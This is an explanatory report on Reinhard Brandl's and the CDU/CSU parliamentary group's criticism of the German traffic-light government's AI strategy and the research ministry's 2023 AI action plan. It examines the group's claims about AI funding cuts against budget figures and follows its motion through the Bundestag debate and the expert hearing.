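# Reinhard Brandl's criticism of the traffic-light government's AI strategy and AI action plan

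## What were the AI strategy and the AI action plan, and what was Brandl's role?

Reinhard Brandl is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). The two parties sit as one group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. From December 2021 the CDU/CSU group was in opposition to the "traffic-light coalition" (*Ampel* in German) of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP), named after the parties' colours. Brandl was the group's spokesman on digital policy in those years. He criticised the coalition over its funding for artificial intelligence, computing power and Germany's place in the international competition.

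The AI strategy is the federal government's overall plan for AI, which Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted in November 2018. The AI action plan is a narrower programme from the research ministry, which announced it in August 2023 and published it in full that November. Brandl's side was in government when the cabinet adopted the strategy, but in opposition when the action plan came out.

### Brandl's career and offices

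Brandl came to digital policy from engineering. According to his official Bundestag biography, he studied industrial engineering in Karlsruhe and Grenoble, was a doctoral candidate at the carmaker BMW from 2003 to 2006, and received his doctorate in 2007 at a chair for internet-based business systems in the Technical University of Munich's informatics faculty. He worked as a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group in 2009 and entered the Bundestag that year as the member for Ingolstadt.

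The Bundestag's *Arbeitskreise und Arbeitsgruppen* (2023), a handbook chapter current as of 8 February 2023, lists Brandl as chair of the CDU/CSU working group on digital affairs for the term that began in 2021. A working group prepares its parliamentary group's line on a subject, and its chair is usually also the spokesman, so the listing is indirect official evidence that Brandl was spokesman. The handbook gives dates for posts that changed hands and none for Brandl's, so he had presumably held it since the start of the term. He still held it when he appeared on *Due Diligence*, a podcast on start-up policy that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, made for the 2025 federal election.

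Brandl was also a full member of the Digital Committee, according to the membership list in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the record of a meeting on 24 May 2023. The parliamentary group's lead on research was Thomas Jarzombek (CDU), who chaired the working group on education and research. Jarzombek was also the parliamentary group's rapporteur when the research ministry reported on its action plan to the Research Committee on 29 November 2023, according to the agenda in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023). The action plan therefore fell within Jarzombek's field, and Brandl approached it from digital policy.

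Criticising the government was part of Brandl's job in opposition. The foreword to CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's *Fraktion direkt* (2022), the group's magazine, describes the duty of the largest opposition group as watching the coalition closely and occasionally rebuking it. The CDU and CSU returned to government in May 2025, and that month the CSU members of the Bundestag elected Brandl their parliamentary secretary, who organises their day-to-day business in the house.

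### The AI strategy and the ministries behind it

Merkel's cabinet, a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, adopted the AI strategy on 15 November 2018. The government wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading location for developing and using AI, and promised at least 100 additional professorships. On 2 December 2020, the same coalition updated the strategy and raised the planned funding from 3 to 5 billion euros by 2025.

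The research, economy and labour ministries jointly led the AI strategy in 2018. CDU ministers ran two of them, Anja Karliczek at research and Peter Altmaier at economy. So when the CDU/CSU group complained in 2023 that the strategy was out of date, it was asking others to renew a text for which its own ministers had been largely responsible. The SPD shared that responsibility, as its labour minister, Hubertus Heil, was one of the joint leads and kept his post under the traffic-light coalition.

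After the change of government, Chancellor Olaf Scholz reorganised digital policy by decree on 8 December 2021. He moved responsibility for national, European and international digital policy from the economy ministry to the transport ministry, which became the ministry for digital affairs and transport under Volker Wissing (Bundestag, 2022). According to *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung*, a set of questions to the government from the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion, Wissing's ministry had to hand video games to the economy ministry, and the chancellery gave up the strategic steering of the federal government's own IT to the interior ministry.

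The AI strategy did not move to Wissing. In March 2024 the federal government, the Bundesregierung (2024), confirmed that research, labour and economy still held the lead. A further split arose over the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which was still under negotiation in 2023. For 2023 the division looked like this:

| Ministry | Minister | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
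| Research | Bettina Stark-Watzinger (FDP) | joint lead on the AI strategy; author of the action plan |
| Economy | Robert Habeck (Greens) | joint lead on the AI strategy and on the AI Act |
| Labour | Hubertus Heil (SPD) | joint lead on the AI strategy |
| Justice | Marco Buschmann (FDP) | joint lead on the AI Act |
| Digital affairs and transport | Volker Wissing (FDP) | digital policy in general, but no lead on the strategy or the AI Act |

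The minister with "digital" in his title therefore led on neither of the government's two main AI files. The CDU/CSU group had attacked this kind of arrangement well before the action plan existed. In a motion about nine months into the coalition's term, the group complained of *Zuständigkeitschaos*, a chaos of responsibilities, and demanded a real digital ministry. It cited the AI Act negotiations as an example of talks in which Germany had to regain the ability to speak and act. Responsibilities did overlap, but the coalition had inherited some of that overlap from Merkel's cabinet, which had put three ministries in charge of the AI strategy.

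### The action plan

Stark-Watzinger presented the key points of the action plan on 23 August 2023. The public got only a short summary that day, and the full text followed on 7 November. In between, the CDU/CSU group sent the federal government (Bundesregierung) a *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of written questions that the government has to answer, asking why the minister had presented a plan without publishing it. The government replied in *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023) that it had released the summary early to discuss the ideas with interested parties. The timing at least partly fits that explanation, since the ministry held two of its expert meetings on AI after the summary was out, on 21 September and 18 October.

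The research ministry (BMBF) wrote the action plan in response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. The ministry thought Germany did good research on AI but earned too little from it, with only a few firms, such as the translation company DeepL, known for commercial success in the field. Its main aim was to turn this research into visible economic results and benefits that ordinary people would notice. It also wanted "technological sovereignty", meaning the ability to develop and use AI systems on Germany's own terms.

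The plan has eleven fields of action in three chapters:

- **Infrastructure:** the research base; a research agenda for less fashionable approaches; computing power and data; AI skills.
- **Application and transfer:** business; health; other social and scientific uses; education.
- **Conditions for success:** European and international cooperation; public dialogue and research across disciplines; regulation.

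For each field, the ministry assessed the current situation, set goals and listed its own contribution. Some of the goals are concrete enough to check. Germany was to overtake Britain in the number of AI publications, and to double its AI patents and draw level with Japan and South Korea. The ministry set no target year for either. Other goals are much vaguer, such as a "substantial" rise in the share of companies that use AI.

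The contributions mostly consist of funding projects and running institutions, which are the things a research ministry can do. On computing power, the ministry pointed to JUPITER, an "exascale" supercomputer at Jülich, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. It was to start work in the last quarter of 2024, and new systems in Munich and Stuttgart were to follow. Smaller firms and start-ups were to get access to AI hardware through "AI service centres". The ministry also planned foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks) for research on the Earth, the environment, energy and climate. The contributions also included new research groups led by women, an action plan for robotics research, and a law to make research data easier to find and link. On the AI Act, the ministry could do little more than argue within the government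 for rules that would leave scientific research alone.

By the ministry's count, 50 measures were already running, and it would add at least 20. The distinction between existing and new measures was not always clear. The August summary listed 150 additional AI professorships under innovations, and the CDU/CSU group took them for a new promise and asked where and by when they would appear. The Bundesregierung answered that they already existed, because universities had filled that many since 2018 with the ministry's support. Some of the new measures had made little progress by November 2023, when the government could name neither a budget nor a starting date for the planned research network on "neurobiologically inspired AI" or for a programme to draw young scientists into digital health research.

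None of this bound the rest of the government. Under the German constitution each minister runs his or her own department independently, within the chancellor's general guidelines, and a programme for the whole government takes a decision by the cabinet. The AI strategy of 2018 was such a decision. The action plan was one minister's programme for her own department, and Stark-Watzinger said so in her foreword: it was "not about a new AI strategy". The BMBF described it as an update of its own contribution to the existing strategy, and as a first step towards reworking that strategy together with the other ministries. (Later descriptions are looser. *AI Action Plan* (2026), an entry in a policy database of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, has it as a strategic update to Germany's national AI strategy.)

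The other ministries had not followed with plans of their own by spring 2024. In March, the CDU/CSU group asked whether the ministries for labour, economy and digital affairs would do so. The government announced no such plans. It answered that the three lead ministries were working together on the strategy and on possible adjustments, and that the OECD was preparing a review of German AI for it. The group had also asked how often the ministries had met to discuss developing the strategy further. The government listed nine entries from August 2022 to February 2024. Five were general meetings of state secretaries on digital policy and two were cabinet retreats. Only a meeting of department heads in April 2023 and a set of five workshops that July had the AI strategy in their title.

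### How the industry reacted

Within the coalition, Holger Mann, the SPD group's rapporteur on the subject, welcomed the full text on the day it came out and presented it as the German answer to ChatGPT (Mann, 2023, *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT*). The reactions of two industry associations are more informative, although both represent companies that stand to gain from public spending on AI.

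Bitkom (2023) welcomed the plan on the day it was announced in August and agreed that German AI research was strong. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, said it was still unclear how the initiative would fit into the government's overall AI strategy, and that this was where action was most needed. He cited a survey of 605 companies with at least 20 employees, in which 24% placed Germany among the world leaders in AI research but only 15% used AI themselves. Rohleder also recalled that Germany had been early with its strategy in 2018 but had then faltered in carrying it out. Merkel was in office for most of the time between the strategy and his statement, so this criticism applies to the CDU and CSU at least as much as to the coalition.

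The other association, the KI Bundesverband (2023), represents some 400 AI companies. In August it also welcomed the initiative, especially the promise of more computing power for start-ups, and called for quick implementation and for the ministries to act together. In its view, Germany had a greater shortage of people putting strategies into practice than of good strategy papers.

The KI Bundesverband (2023) was somewhat less enthusiastic once the full text was out. In a second statement, on 8 November, it still called the plan an important commitment and a clear stocktaking, but said it lacked a response from the government as a whole and a breakdown of the ministry's AI budget by measure. The association was openly disappointed that the ministry wanted to expand existing supercomputing centres, which serve science in general, and had planned no large data centres dedicated to AI. It also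 found no explanation of how AI companies were supposed to get through the slow procedure for booking time on the public machines. The complaint that nobody was steering AI policy as a whole therefore came from supporters of the action plan as well as from the opposition.

### How an opposition motion travels

An opposition group has no ministry, so it works through speeches, written questions and motions. A motion (*Antrag*) asks the Bundestag to state a position and to call on the government to act. It is not a bill, and the government has no legal duty to comply even if the Bundestag adopts it. Motions follow a fairly fixed form. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion, 2023), the group's main motion on AI, opens with the formula that the Bundestag should resolve what follows, then lists what the Bundestag "notes" and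 finally sets out the demands on the government. The group's leaders sign for all its members, so the text belongs to the whole group, unlike a speech in the debate, which is the speaker's own.

The full chamber then holds a first debate on the motion and normally refers it to the committees. On 13 October 2023, for instance, members debated a CDU/CSU motion on the AI Act together with one from the far-right AfD and sent both to committee, with the Digital Committee in the lead, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The lead committee may invite experts to a public hearing, and must hold one if a quarter of its members insist. The CDU/CSU group held a little over a quarter of all seats in the Bundestag, so it had roughly enough members to force a hearing alone.

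At the end, the lead committee writes a report and recommends that the chamber accept or reject the motion. This can take a long time. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), on a CDU/CSU motion against "standstill and unclear responsibilities" in digital policy, dates from 3 July 2023, a year and a half into the coalition's term. The chamber then votes on the recommendation. The governing parties have a majority in both the committee and the chamber, so an opposition motion nearly always fails. A motion lapses if the Bundestag's term ends before the vote.

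## Did the government cut money for AI, as Brandl said?

Brandl was partly right. In the draft budget for 2024, the government cut two of the research ministry's AI lines by almost a quarter, but the ministry's own total for AI rose in the same draft. Brandl's speech was mostly about a different ministry, Volker Wissing's, and digital spending in general. The answer therefore depends on which ministry a figure comes from and whether it describes a draft budget, a final budget or actual spending.

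### The speech of 28 September 2023

Brandl made his accusation in a debate on the national data strategy, the coalition's plan to get companies, researchers and public bodies to share and use more data. The Bundestag also debated the CDU/CSU group's AI motion that day, but Brandl did not speak on it. In the data debate, according to the transcript of the Deutscher Bundestag (2023), he said the coalition was celebrating itself in the chamber while Wissing sat 100 metres away in the budget committee, presenting his plans. Brandl had three complaints about money:

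- There would be no "digital budget", although the coalition had promised more money for digitalisation in its coalition agreement.
- Wissing was cutting digital spending in his own ministry by 25%. Brandl said the lawnmower was going over 5G, AI and broadband.
- The government was dissolving the special fund for digital infrastructure, and 1.5 billion euros would be lost to digital purposes.

This was the only time he mentioned AI in the speech. He then turned to the data strategy, which he said had no measurable target and no clear responsibility by which anyone could later judge the government. He called it "only a roadmap". Franziska Hoppermann (CDU) had made much the same complaint shortly before him, but described the roadmap in more detail, as one page with a bar chart showing seven planned laws and the new data institutions by quarter. So the strategy had some dates, although these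 are not targets for what the laws should achieve. The AI action plan, by contrast, had a few goals that one could check.

Armand Zorn (SPD) spoke next and did not address the funding. He argued that the data strategy would help smaller firms, only 8% of which used AI according to a 2021 study for the economy ministry. He also cited a Bertelsmann Foundation study, according to which the coalition had already carried out 63% of its plans. That figure covered the coalition's whole programme. On digital policy alone, Bitkom counted 98 of 334 projects (29%) as finished when the government presented its draft budget for 2025.

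### The special fund

A special fund (*Sondervermögen*) is money that the government keeps outside the regular budget for a stated purpose. This one held the proceeds from awarding mobile phone frequencies and paid for broadband and the *DigitalPakt Schule*, a programme for digital equipment in schools. Brandl calculated that finance minister Christian Lindner (FDP) would move 4.2 billion euros from the fund into the budget but set aside only 2.7 billion for digital purposes. He said the remaining 1.5 billion would be *verfrühstückt* (frittered away).

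Both of his starting figures were correct. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Beschlussempfehlung und Erster Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (2023), a budget committee report of 7 December, gives the same 4.2 and 2.7 billion, although the 4.2 billion was an estimate until the fund closed its 2023 accounts. The government said it was dissolving the fund because all federal income and spending should normally go through one budget, and nothing justified an exception any more.

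The subtraction is less convincing. The 4.2 billion was what the government expected to take out of the fund, while the 2.7 billion was what the fund's programmes were due to cost in 2024 alone. The programmes would still cost money after 2024, and the general budget would then have to pay. The government apparently planned for this, as heise online's *Budget* has broadband funding rising again to 2.93 billion euros in the plans for 2025. Brandl was right, however, that the money was no longer earmarked for digital projects. Once the fund was gone, no rule reserved the other 1.5 billion, or the proceeds of future frequency awards, for them.

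Members of the coalition heckled Brandl on this point, and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP) called out that the money was already committed. If so, the government owed it to approved projects even if the fund was dissolved. Brandl's own CDU/CSU group had given this claim some support for the schools programme two days earlier, when it wrote in a budget amendment that the 6.5 billion euros of federal money for the DigitalPakt were almost completely committed.

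Maik Außendorf (Greens) shouted that the CDU and CSU had always wanted to dissolve the fund themselves, but he offered no evidence. The idea did have support outside the coalition. DSi, the research institute of the German taxpayers' association, welcomed the plan to move the fund into the regular budget by 30 March 2024 in *Den Abbau von Sondervermögen forcieren* (2023). In *Sondervermögen abbauen Haushaltsklarheit schaffen* (2023), it had also doubted that the government would manage to spend the 4.8 billion euros it had planned from the fund for 2023. Part of that sum may never have been realistic, so the cut to 2.7 billion may be less steep than it looks.

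### Wissing's 25 percent

Brandl did not say which budget lines he had added up to reach 25%. Funke-Kaiser dismissed the figure as a smokescreen but gave no other number, and it remains unconfirmed. Even if it was right for the draft budget, it may not have been right for the final one. After the budget committee's final session on the 2024 budget, Bitkom noted that Wissing's ministry would get more money for investment in digitalisation than the government had first planned.

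A cut to AI funding in Wissing's ministry is easier to show one year later. heise online reported that the ministry's funding for innovative uses of AI was 60.6 million euros in 2024 and about 11 million less in the plans for 2025, a fall of about 18%.

The industry's comments suggest that Brandl's criticism was stronger on digital spending in general than on AI. The KI Bundesverband (2022) accused the coalition of slowing down and neglecting its digital goals in the 2023 budget, but welcomed a general increase in funding for AI and data infrastructure. In August 2023, it praised the research ministry's AI investments and contrasted them with a chronic shortage of money in the digital budgets of several other ministries.

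### The group's figures for the research ministry

In its AI motion of 19 September 2023, the CDU/CSU parliamentary group wrote that the draft budget for 2024 would cut AI spending by about a quarter and reduce funding for AI computing infrastructure from 24 to 18 million euros. This claim concerns Stark-Watzinger's research ministry and is unrelated to Brandl's 25% figure.

The group's claim is easy to check because the research ministry (BMBF) gave the Research Committee a table of its draft budget. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2024) reproduces that table. The last row below is the ministry's own total for AI, from the action plan.

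| Million euros | 2022, spent | 2023, planned | 2024, draft | Change 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology, software and AI | 149.3 | 165.5 | 128.0 | −22.7% |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | 8.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | −25.0% |
| AI competence centres at universities | 30.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| Investment in supercomputing, microelectronics and digitalisation | 108.2 | 116.6 | 193.8 | +66.2% |
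| All AI spending, as the ministry counted it | 280.4 | 427.2 | 483.3 | +13.1% |

The first two rows together fall by 23%, from 189.5 to 146 million euros, so "about a quarter" is a fair description, if slightly rounded up. With the AI competence centres included, the fall is only 18%. The cut was also a choice, not just part of general austerity. The ministry's whole budget was to shrink by 5.4%, but lower student aid and the end of a one-off payment to students account for more than the entire decrease. Its project funding, which includes the two shrinking lines, was to grow by 2.1%.

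Two things weaken the group's case. First, the larger line also funds software and information technology unrelated to AI, and "artificial intelligence" was only added to its name in the 2024 draft. Second, the group compared one plan with another, and a lower plan does not have to mean lower spending. The ministry spent only 8 million euros from the infrastructure line in 2022, so even the reduced 18 million would have been more than double that.

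The group also did little to get the money back. On 26 September 2023, a week after its motion, it tabled three amendments to the research budget, none of them for AI funding. It wanted money for research on Long Covid and at universities of applied sciences, a competition to build two fusion reactors, and a new DigitalPakt for schools. In the motion itself, the group made demands only "within the available budget".

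### The coalition's figures

When the Research Committee rejected the motion in June 2024, the coalition's SPD group replied that the government had more than quadrupled its AI investment, from 85 million euros in 2020 to over 400 million in 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 2024). These figures cover only the research ministry. They match the action plan, which lists 85.7 million for 2020, 120.2 million for 2021 and the amounts in the table above for later years.

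The comparison is problematic because it sets money spent in 2020 against the 427.2 million planned for 2023 in the action plan. The ministry also changed how it counted in between. The government explained in its November 2023 answer to the group that reports up to 2022 had covered only the ministry's share of the extra money that came with the AI strategy. For the action plan, the ministry also counted projects that clearly involved AI but were paid for from other funds. The government called the figures for 2022 and those from 2023 onward "only partly comparable". Some of the growth therefore comes from the change of definition, but the government did not say how much.

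Much of the money also predated the coalition. Merkel's government had set aside 2 billion euros for AI in its 2020 stimulus package. The research ministry's draft budget for 2024 included 232.8 million euros of this, nearly half of the 483.3 million the ministry planned for AI that year.

The action plan gives a total of more than 1.6 billion euros for AI during the parliamentary term, but the yearly amounts for 2022 to 2024 add up to only 1.19 billion. When the CDU/CSU group asked about the difference, the government replied that the 1.6 billion included money already committed to projects and "commitment authorisations" in the 2024 draft budget, which allow a ministry to sign contracts that it will pay for in later years. All of it depended on future budgets, and the government could not yet give details for 2025. About 400 million of the 1.6 billion was therefore not yet assigned to any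 particular year.

In the committee, the Greens instead criticized the previous government, saying that only half of the 5 billion euros meant for the AI strategy had gone into it. The government's own figures roughly support this. By October 2023 it had budgeted 3.5 billion euros of additional money for the years up to 2025, of which it had spent 1.57 billion and committed another 1.25 billion. Together, that is 2.82 billion, or 56% of the 5 billion. But the traffic-light coalition had been in office for almost two years by then, so it shared responsibility for the slow spending. Any unused money would also weaken the CDU/CSU group's complaint, because it would mean that slow spending was a problem as well as the size of the budget.

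### Why the total rose while two AI lines fell

The research ministry has no separate budget for AI. It funds AI through many budget lines, from health research to professorships, and said it could not cleanly separate AI projects from the rest. The group's figure of a "quarter" matches two of the lines with AI in their names but leaves out the competence centres, whose funding stayed level. The coalition was describing the same draft budget but used the ministry's estimate across all lines.

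The ministry's AI total was to rise by 56 million euros in 2024, while the two lines fell by 43.5 million. If the ministry counted both lines fully as AI, it must have expected to spend about 100 million more on AI elsewhere in its budget. Supercomputing is an obvious candidate, since investment in that line was to rise by 77 million. But supercomputers are also used for climate research, physics and other work, and the ministry did not publish how much of the increase it counted as AI.

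Timing probably matters as well, because research grants run for several years. A ministry can spend more and more on projects it approved earlier while having little left for new ones. In its answer of November 2023, the government listed about 10 million euros for new AI projects in 2024 from the software and AI line, 2.9 million from a health data line and 2.4 million from IT security. It had not yet planned any new AI projects for most of the other lines the group had asked about. Together these sums come to about 15 million, or 3% of the AI total for that year. New projects usually cost little in their first year, so this understates what they would cost later. Still, it is better evidence for the opposition's case than the quarter it complained about, because nearly all of the money seems to have been committed already, even though the total was growing.

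### From the draft to the final budget

In September 2023, the two sides were arguing entirely about a July draft of the 2024 budget. In November, a Federal Constitutional Court ruling on borrowed money forced the coalition to start again, and it reworked the budget within four weeks, according to the FDP-Fraktion's *Hintergrundinformationen zur Koalitionseinigung zum Bundeshaushalt 2024* (2023).

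This left the research ministry with 200 million euros to save. The SPD parliamentary group called that comparatively mild in *Einzelplan für Bildung und Forschung im Hauhaltsausschuss beschlossen* (2024), but was less happy that part of the saving was a *globale Minderausgabe*. This is a general target that a ministry has to meet somewhere in its budget during the year, so even the final budget does not settle how much each programme will get.

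The federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2025), later put the research ministry's planned budget for 2024 at 21.5 billion euros, up from 20.3 billion in the draft and the same as in 2023. The overall cut in the draft had therefore disappeared, but these totals do not show whether the AI budget lines recovered too. The group's "quarter" applies to the draft, so it cannot be taken as the amount by which AI funding fell in 2024.

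### AI money since 2025

The coalition broke up in November 2024 over the 2025 budget, so the planned cut to Wissing's AI budget line never became law in that form. The new government of CDU/CSU and SPD wrote its own draft. In *Bundeshaushalt 2025*, Höslinger (2025) compared the two drafts across more than 5,700 spending items and found clear growth in social and defence spending.

Comparisons have become harder since then, because the new government created a large special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality and can move spending there from the regular budget. For example, according to Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), the government is moving the justice ministry's money for digitalising the courts into the special fund and raising it from 50 to 70 million euros. Bitkom welcomed the increase but warned that it must not be a mere bookkeeping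 shift. Brandl objected in 2023 when the traffic-light government dissolved a special fund for digital purposes, and his own side now pays for some digital projects from a new one.

The Bundesrechnungshof puts the research ministry's total budget at 22.4 billion euros in the new government's draft for 2025 and 21.3 billion in the draft for 2026. The ministry now also covers technology and space, so these amounts are not directly comparable with Stark-Watzinger's. The CDU advertises its support for AI. In *Bundesregierung fördert KI*, an article on the party's website from 1 December, Kerl (2026) quotes digital minister Karsten Wildberger as saying that more AI could make growth of over 4 or 5% realistic. Neither this growth forecast nor the ministry totals show how much the government spends on AI, so it is still unclear whether the CDU/CSU-led government spends more on it than the coalition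 did.

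## What did the CDU/CSU group want instead of the action plan?

The CDU/CSU group wanted the government to give AI start-ups more computing power and to buy their products at an early stage. These were the most important of the nine demands in its motion of 19 September 2023. The group had written nearly all of the demands before Stark-Watzinger announced the action plan, so they were not really a counter-proposal. The research ministry had similar ideas on several points, and the two sides mostly disagreed about whether the government was carrying out these ideas.

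Brandl did not sit on the Research Committee, which handled the motion. The criticism of the action plan in the committee and in the debate on the motion came from his colleagues, above all Thomas Jarzombek, not from Brandl himself.

### From position paper to motion

The demands come from the CDU/CSU group's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft*, a position paper adopted on 4 July 2023, seven weeks before the minister's announcement. The paper had eight demands, and the group later split the one on computing power into two. In July, the group still welcomed that the coalition was continuing AI measures from Merkel's time, such as the competence centres and 100 AI professorships, and complained only that the coalition had added no new ideas.

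By September the praise had gone, and the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion made three complaints about the research ministry's work:

- The AI strategy would be five years old in November, and Stark-Watzinger had failed to push for an ambitious update within the government.
- The action plan she had announced covered many tasks that everyone knew were waiting, but it was unclear how she would pay for them.
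- The government had planned up to 30 AI professorships through the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation by 2024 and had not filled them all. Jarzombek said in the debate that only a little over half were filled.

The group could only judge the plan by its short summary, because the full text came out seven weeks after the motion. Its complaint about the 2018 strategy was stronger. Even Kai Gehring, the Green chair of the Research Committee, said in the debate that the strategy urgently needed an update. But Stark-Watzinger shared the lead on it with two other ministers, so she could not have renewed it alone.

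### The nine demands

The group called on the government to:

1. expand the existing supercomputing centres so that developers could build large AI models there;
2. give start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers their own access, with their own resources;
3. draw up a strategy for open-source AI, partly by developing the Sovereign Tech Fund, which supports open-source software;
4. act as an anchor customer for German AI start-ups;
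5. support AI companies that grow out of universities and help them meet the requirements of venture capital investors;
6. build a cluster of "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, and open it for experiments;
7. connect quantum computers to supercomputers and fund machine learning that uses them;
8. provide AI software that federal offices and educational institutions can run on their own servers;
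9. recruit more AI specialists and secure long-term funding for the AI professorships.

The group demanded software on the state's own servers because it feared that employees who used ChatGPT at work would pass internal knowledge to an outside company. None of its nine demands included a sum of money or a deadline.

### Why computing power came first

A foundation model learns by processing a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. This takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and graphics processors (GPUs) can do many of them at the same time. The group reasoned that complex or varied data require more passes and therefore more computing power. The number of available GPUs thus limits how complex a model a developer can train.

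Germany already had three large public computing centres, which work together as the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. The CDU/CSU group listed their main machines and peak speeds in petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). SuperMUC-NG in Garching, near Munich, reached 26.9 petaflops and Hawk in Stuttgart just under 26. The JUWELS Booster at Jülich reached 73, with 3,744 GPUs from the American company Nvidia. Jülich was planning to install the much faster JUPITER by 2025.

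The group wanted to add AI hardware to these centres instead of building a new one. A new site would need its own buildings, power supply, data lines and cooling, and the group thought this could hardly be done in a realistic time. It otherwise praised the KI Bundesverband's LEAM project for large European AI models, which included a computing centre of its own. Barbara Benkstein (AfD) put the cost at about 300 million euros and asked why the group mentioned LEAM in its introduction but not in its demands.

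The action plan took the same approach, so the KI Bundesverband's complaint about the missing AI data centre applied almost as much to the motion. The CDU/CSU group went further on access, calling for a separate management structure that would give start-ups and smaller firms priority, without complicated applications or competition from other users. Scientists normally apply for time on these machines, so firms may otherwise have to compete with projects such as climate models or physics simulations.

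The group did not mention that its demand could conflict with European Union law, which restricts state aid to companies and can count cheap computing time as such aid. Mario Brandenburg (FDP), parliamentary state secretary at the research ministry, told the Research Committee in November 2023 that the ministry wanted to open the machines to start-ups for the "pre-commercial" phase, in line with these rules. Start-ups could then test early models without relying on the large American cloud companies. The ministry's plan was narrower than the group's demand but more specific about what the law allowed.

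### The state as first customer

A young company often struggles to find its first buyer. An anchor customer solves this by ordering a product before it is finished. The group had in mind "pre-commercial procurement", in which the state describes what it needs, companies compete, and the winners receive paid development contracts. Unlike an ordinary grant, this gives a start-up a customer as well as money.

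The group wrote that the state had already tested the method successfully with space launchers and quantum technology in the previous term, citing a 600-million-euro programme of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The motion offers little evidence of this success, since it gives no results from the earlier contracts. The group wanted SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, to design a version for AI, but did not say what the state should order, although AI software for federal offices would have been an obvious candidate.

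Politicians on the left objected to the idea. Petra Sitte (Left Party) supported help for start-ups but opposed the state creating a market and carrying the risks alone. Holger Mann (SPD) went through the list of things the group wanted the state to provide and asked what was left for businesses to do. He then said, somewhat inconsistently, that the government was already doing almost all of it and that the research ministry would become an anchor customer itself.

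### The debate and the full action plan

The Bundestag debated the motion on 28 September 2023. According to the transcript, Jarzombek began with a study by the German Economic Institute (IW), which estimated that AI could add 330 billion euros to the German economy. He said Google had commissioned the study and expected a share of those billions. He argued that Germany should win this market for its own companies and had to get "off the spectators' bench and onto the pitch".

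Nadine Schön (CDU) asked why there was an action plan instead of a new strategy. She suggested that either the ministries had again failed to agree or the subject was not important enough to them. Katrin Staffler (CSU) compared the plan to a parcel that had been announced but not yet delivered. She recommended Bavaria as a model, citing its 100 additional AI professorships and its network of researchers and companies.

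The coalition did not reject the demands in principle. Holger Becker (SPD) called many of them sensible and supported more supercomputing and easier access to it, but said the government had already carried out most of the demands or was preparing to do so. For example, its 2024 draft budget increased funding for the Sovereign Tech Fund. Other coalition speakers criticised the demands for leaving out how AI would change people's jobs (Omid Nouripour, Greens), civil rights (Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, FDP) and bringing more women into the field (Carolin Wagner, SPD).

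The group's criticism became harsher after the full plan came out. On 29 November, according to the Bundestag, Jarzombek told the Research Committee that one action plan after another was a "simulation of government work" and that this one was "hot air". The only new thing he had heard was a funding programme for generative AI, which he said the committee should discuss instead of making so much of the rest. He saw only declarations of intent on computing power for start-ups, and he found the federal government completely inactive as a customer. He contrasted it with Baden-Württemberg, which was working with the German AI company Aleph Alpha on F13, an assistant for its civil servants.

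Jarzombek exaggerated how little was new, but some of the new measures did lack a budget and a starting date, so his point about declarations of intent was fair. Brandenburg agreed with him that the state should see itself as an anchor customer, and presented this as a way to achieve something with less money. He did not name any AI product that the federal government had ordered.

### The long wait for a hearing

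On 16 October 2023, the group asked for an expert hearing, and it sent reminders twice in February. It had enough members to insist on a hearing, but evidently could not get one quickly. It then used a rule that lets a parliamentary group demand a progress report on a motion stuck in committee. The Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) records the resulting argument of 10 April. The SPD answered that the group could have had its motion discussed together with the action plan in November, and suspected that it mainly wanted publicity. The parties had provisionally agreed on a date for the hearing that same day.

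The hearing took place on 15 May 2024, almost eight months after the debate. Jarzombek admitted he had needed to reread the motion to see what was in it.

### What the experts said

The seven experts disagreed most about where to train large models, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024). Jörg Bienert, president of the KI Bundesverband, wanted supercomputers dedicated to AI. The research ministry had started to open the Gauss centres to companies, which he welcomed in principle, but he found the process slow and laborious. He said OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project that had built a fairly small language model, had lost a lot of time because the computer at Jülich was not available, and he expected the same problem with larger models. The 260-page LEAM plan had been well received, he said, but then there was no money for it.

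Boris Hollas, of the Dresden University of Applied Sciences, also opposed training the largest models on the research machines, because this would occupy the machines for weeks and keep doctoral students from continuing their work. He preferred a separate European computer in a country with cheaper electricity, such as Norway. He thought companies were better off with commercial cloud services, because they needed products made for them as well as computing power.

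Kristian Kersting, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, called for a national strategy for AI computing. He argued that AI models should not have to compete with weather models for computing time. His centre, hessian.AI, had built a machine with about 700 GPUs with the ministry's support, which he compared with 10,000 at the American company Meta. He also complained that a research proposal could be almost out of date by the time he submitted it.

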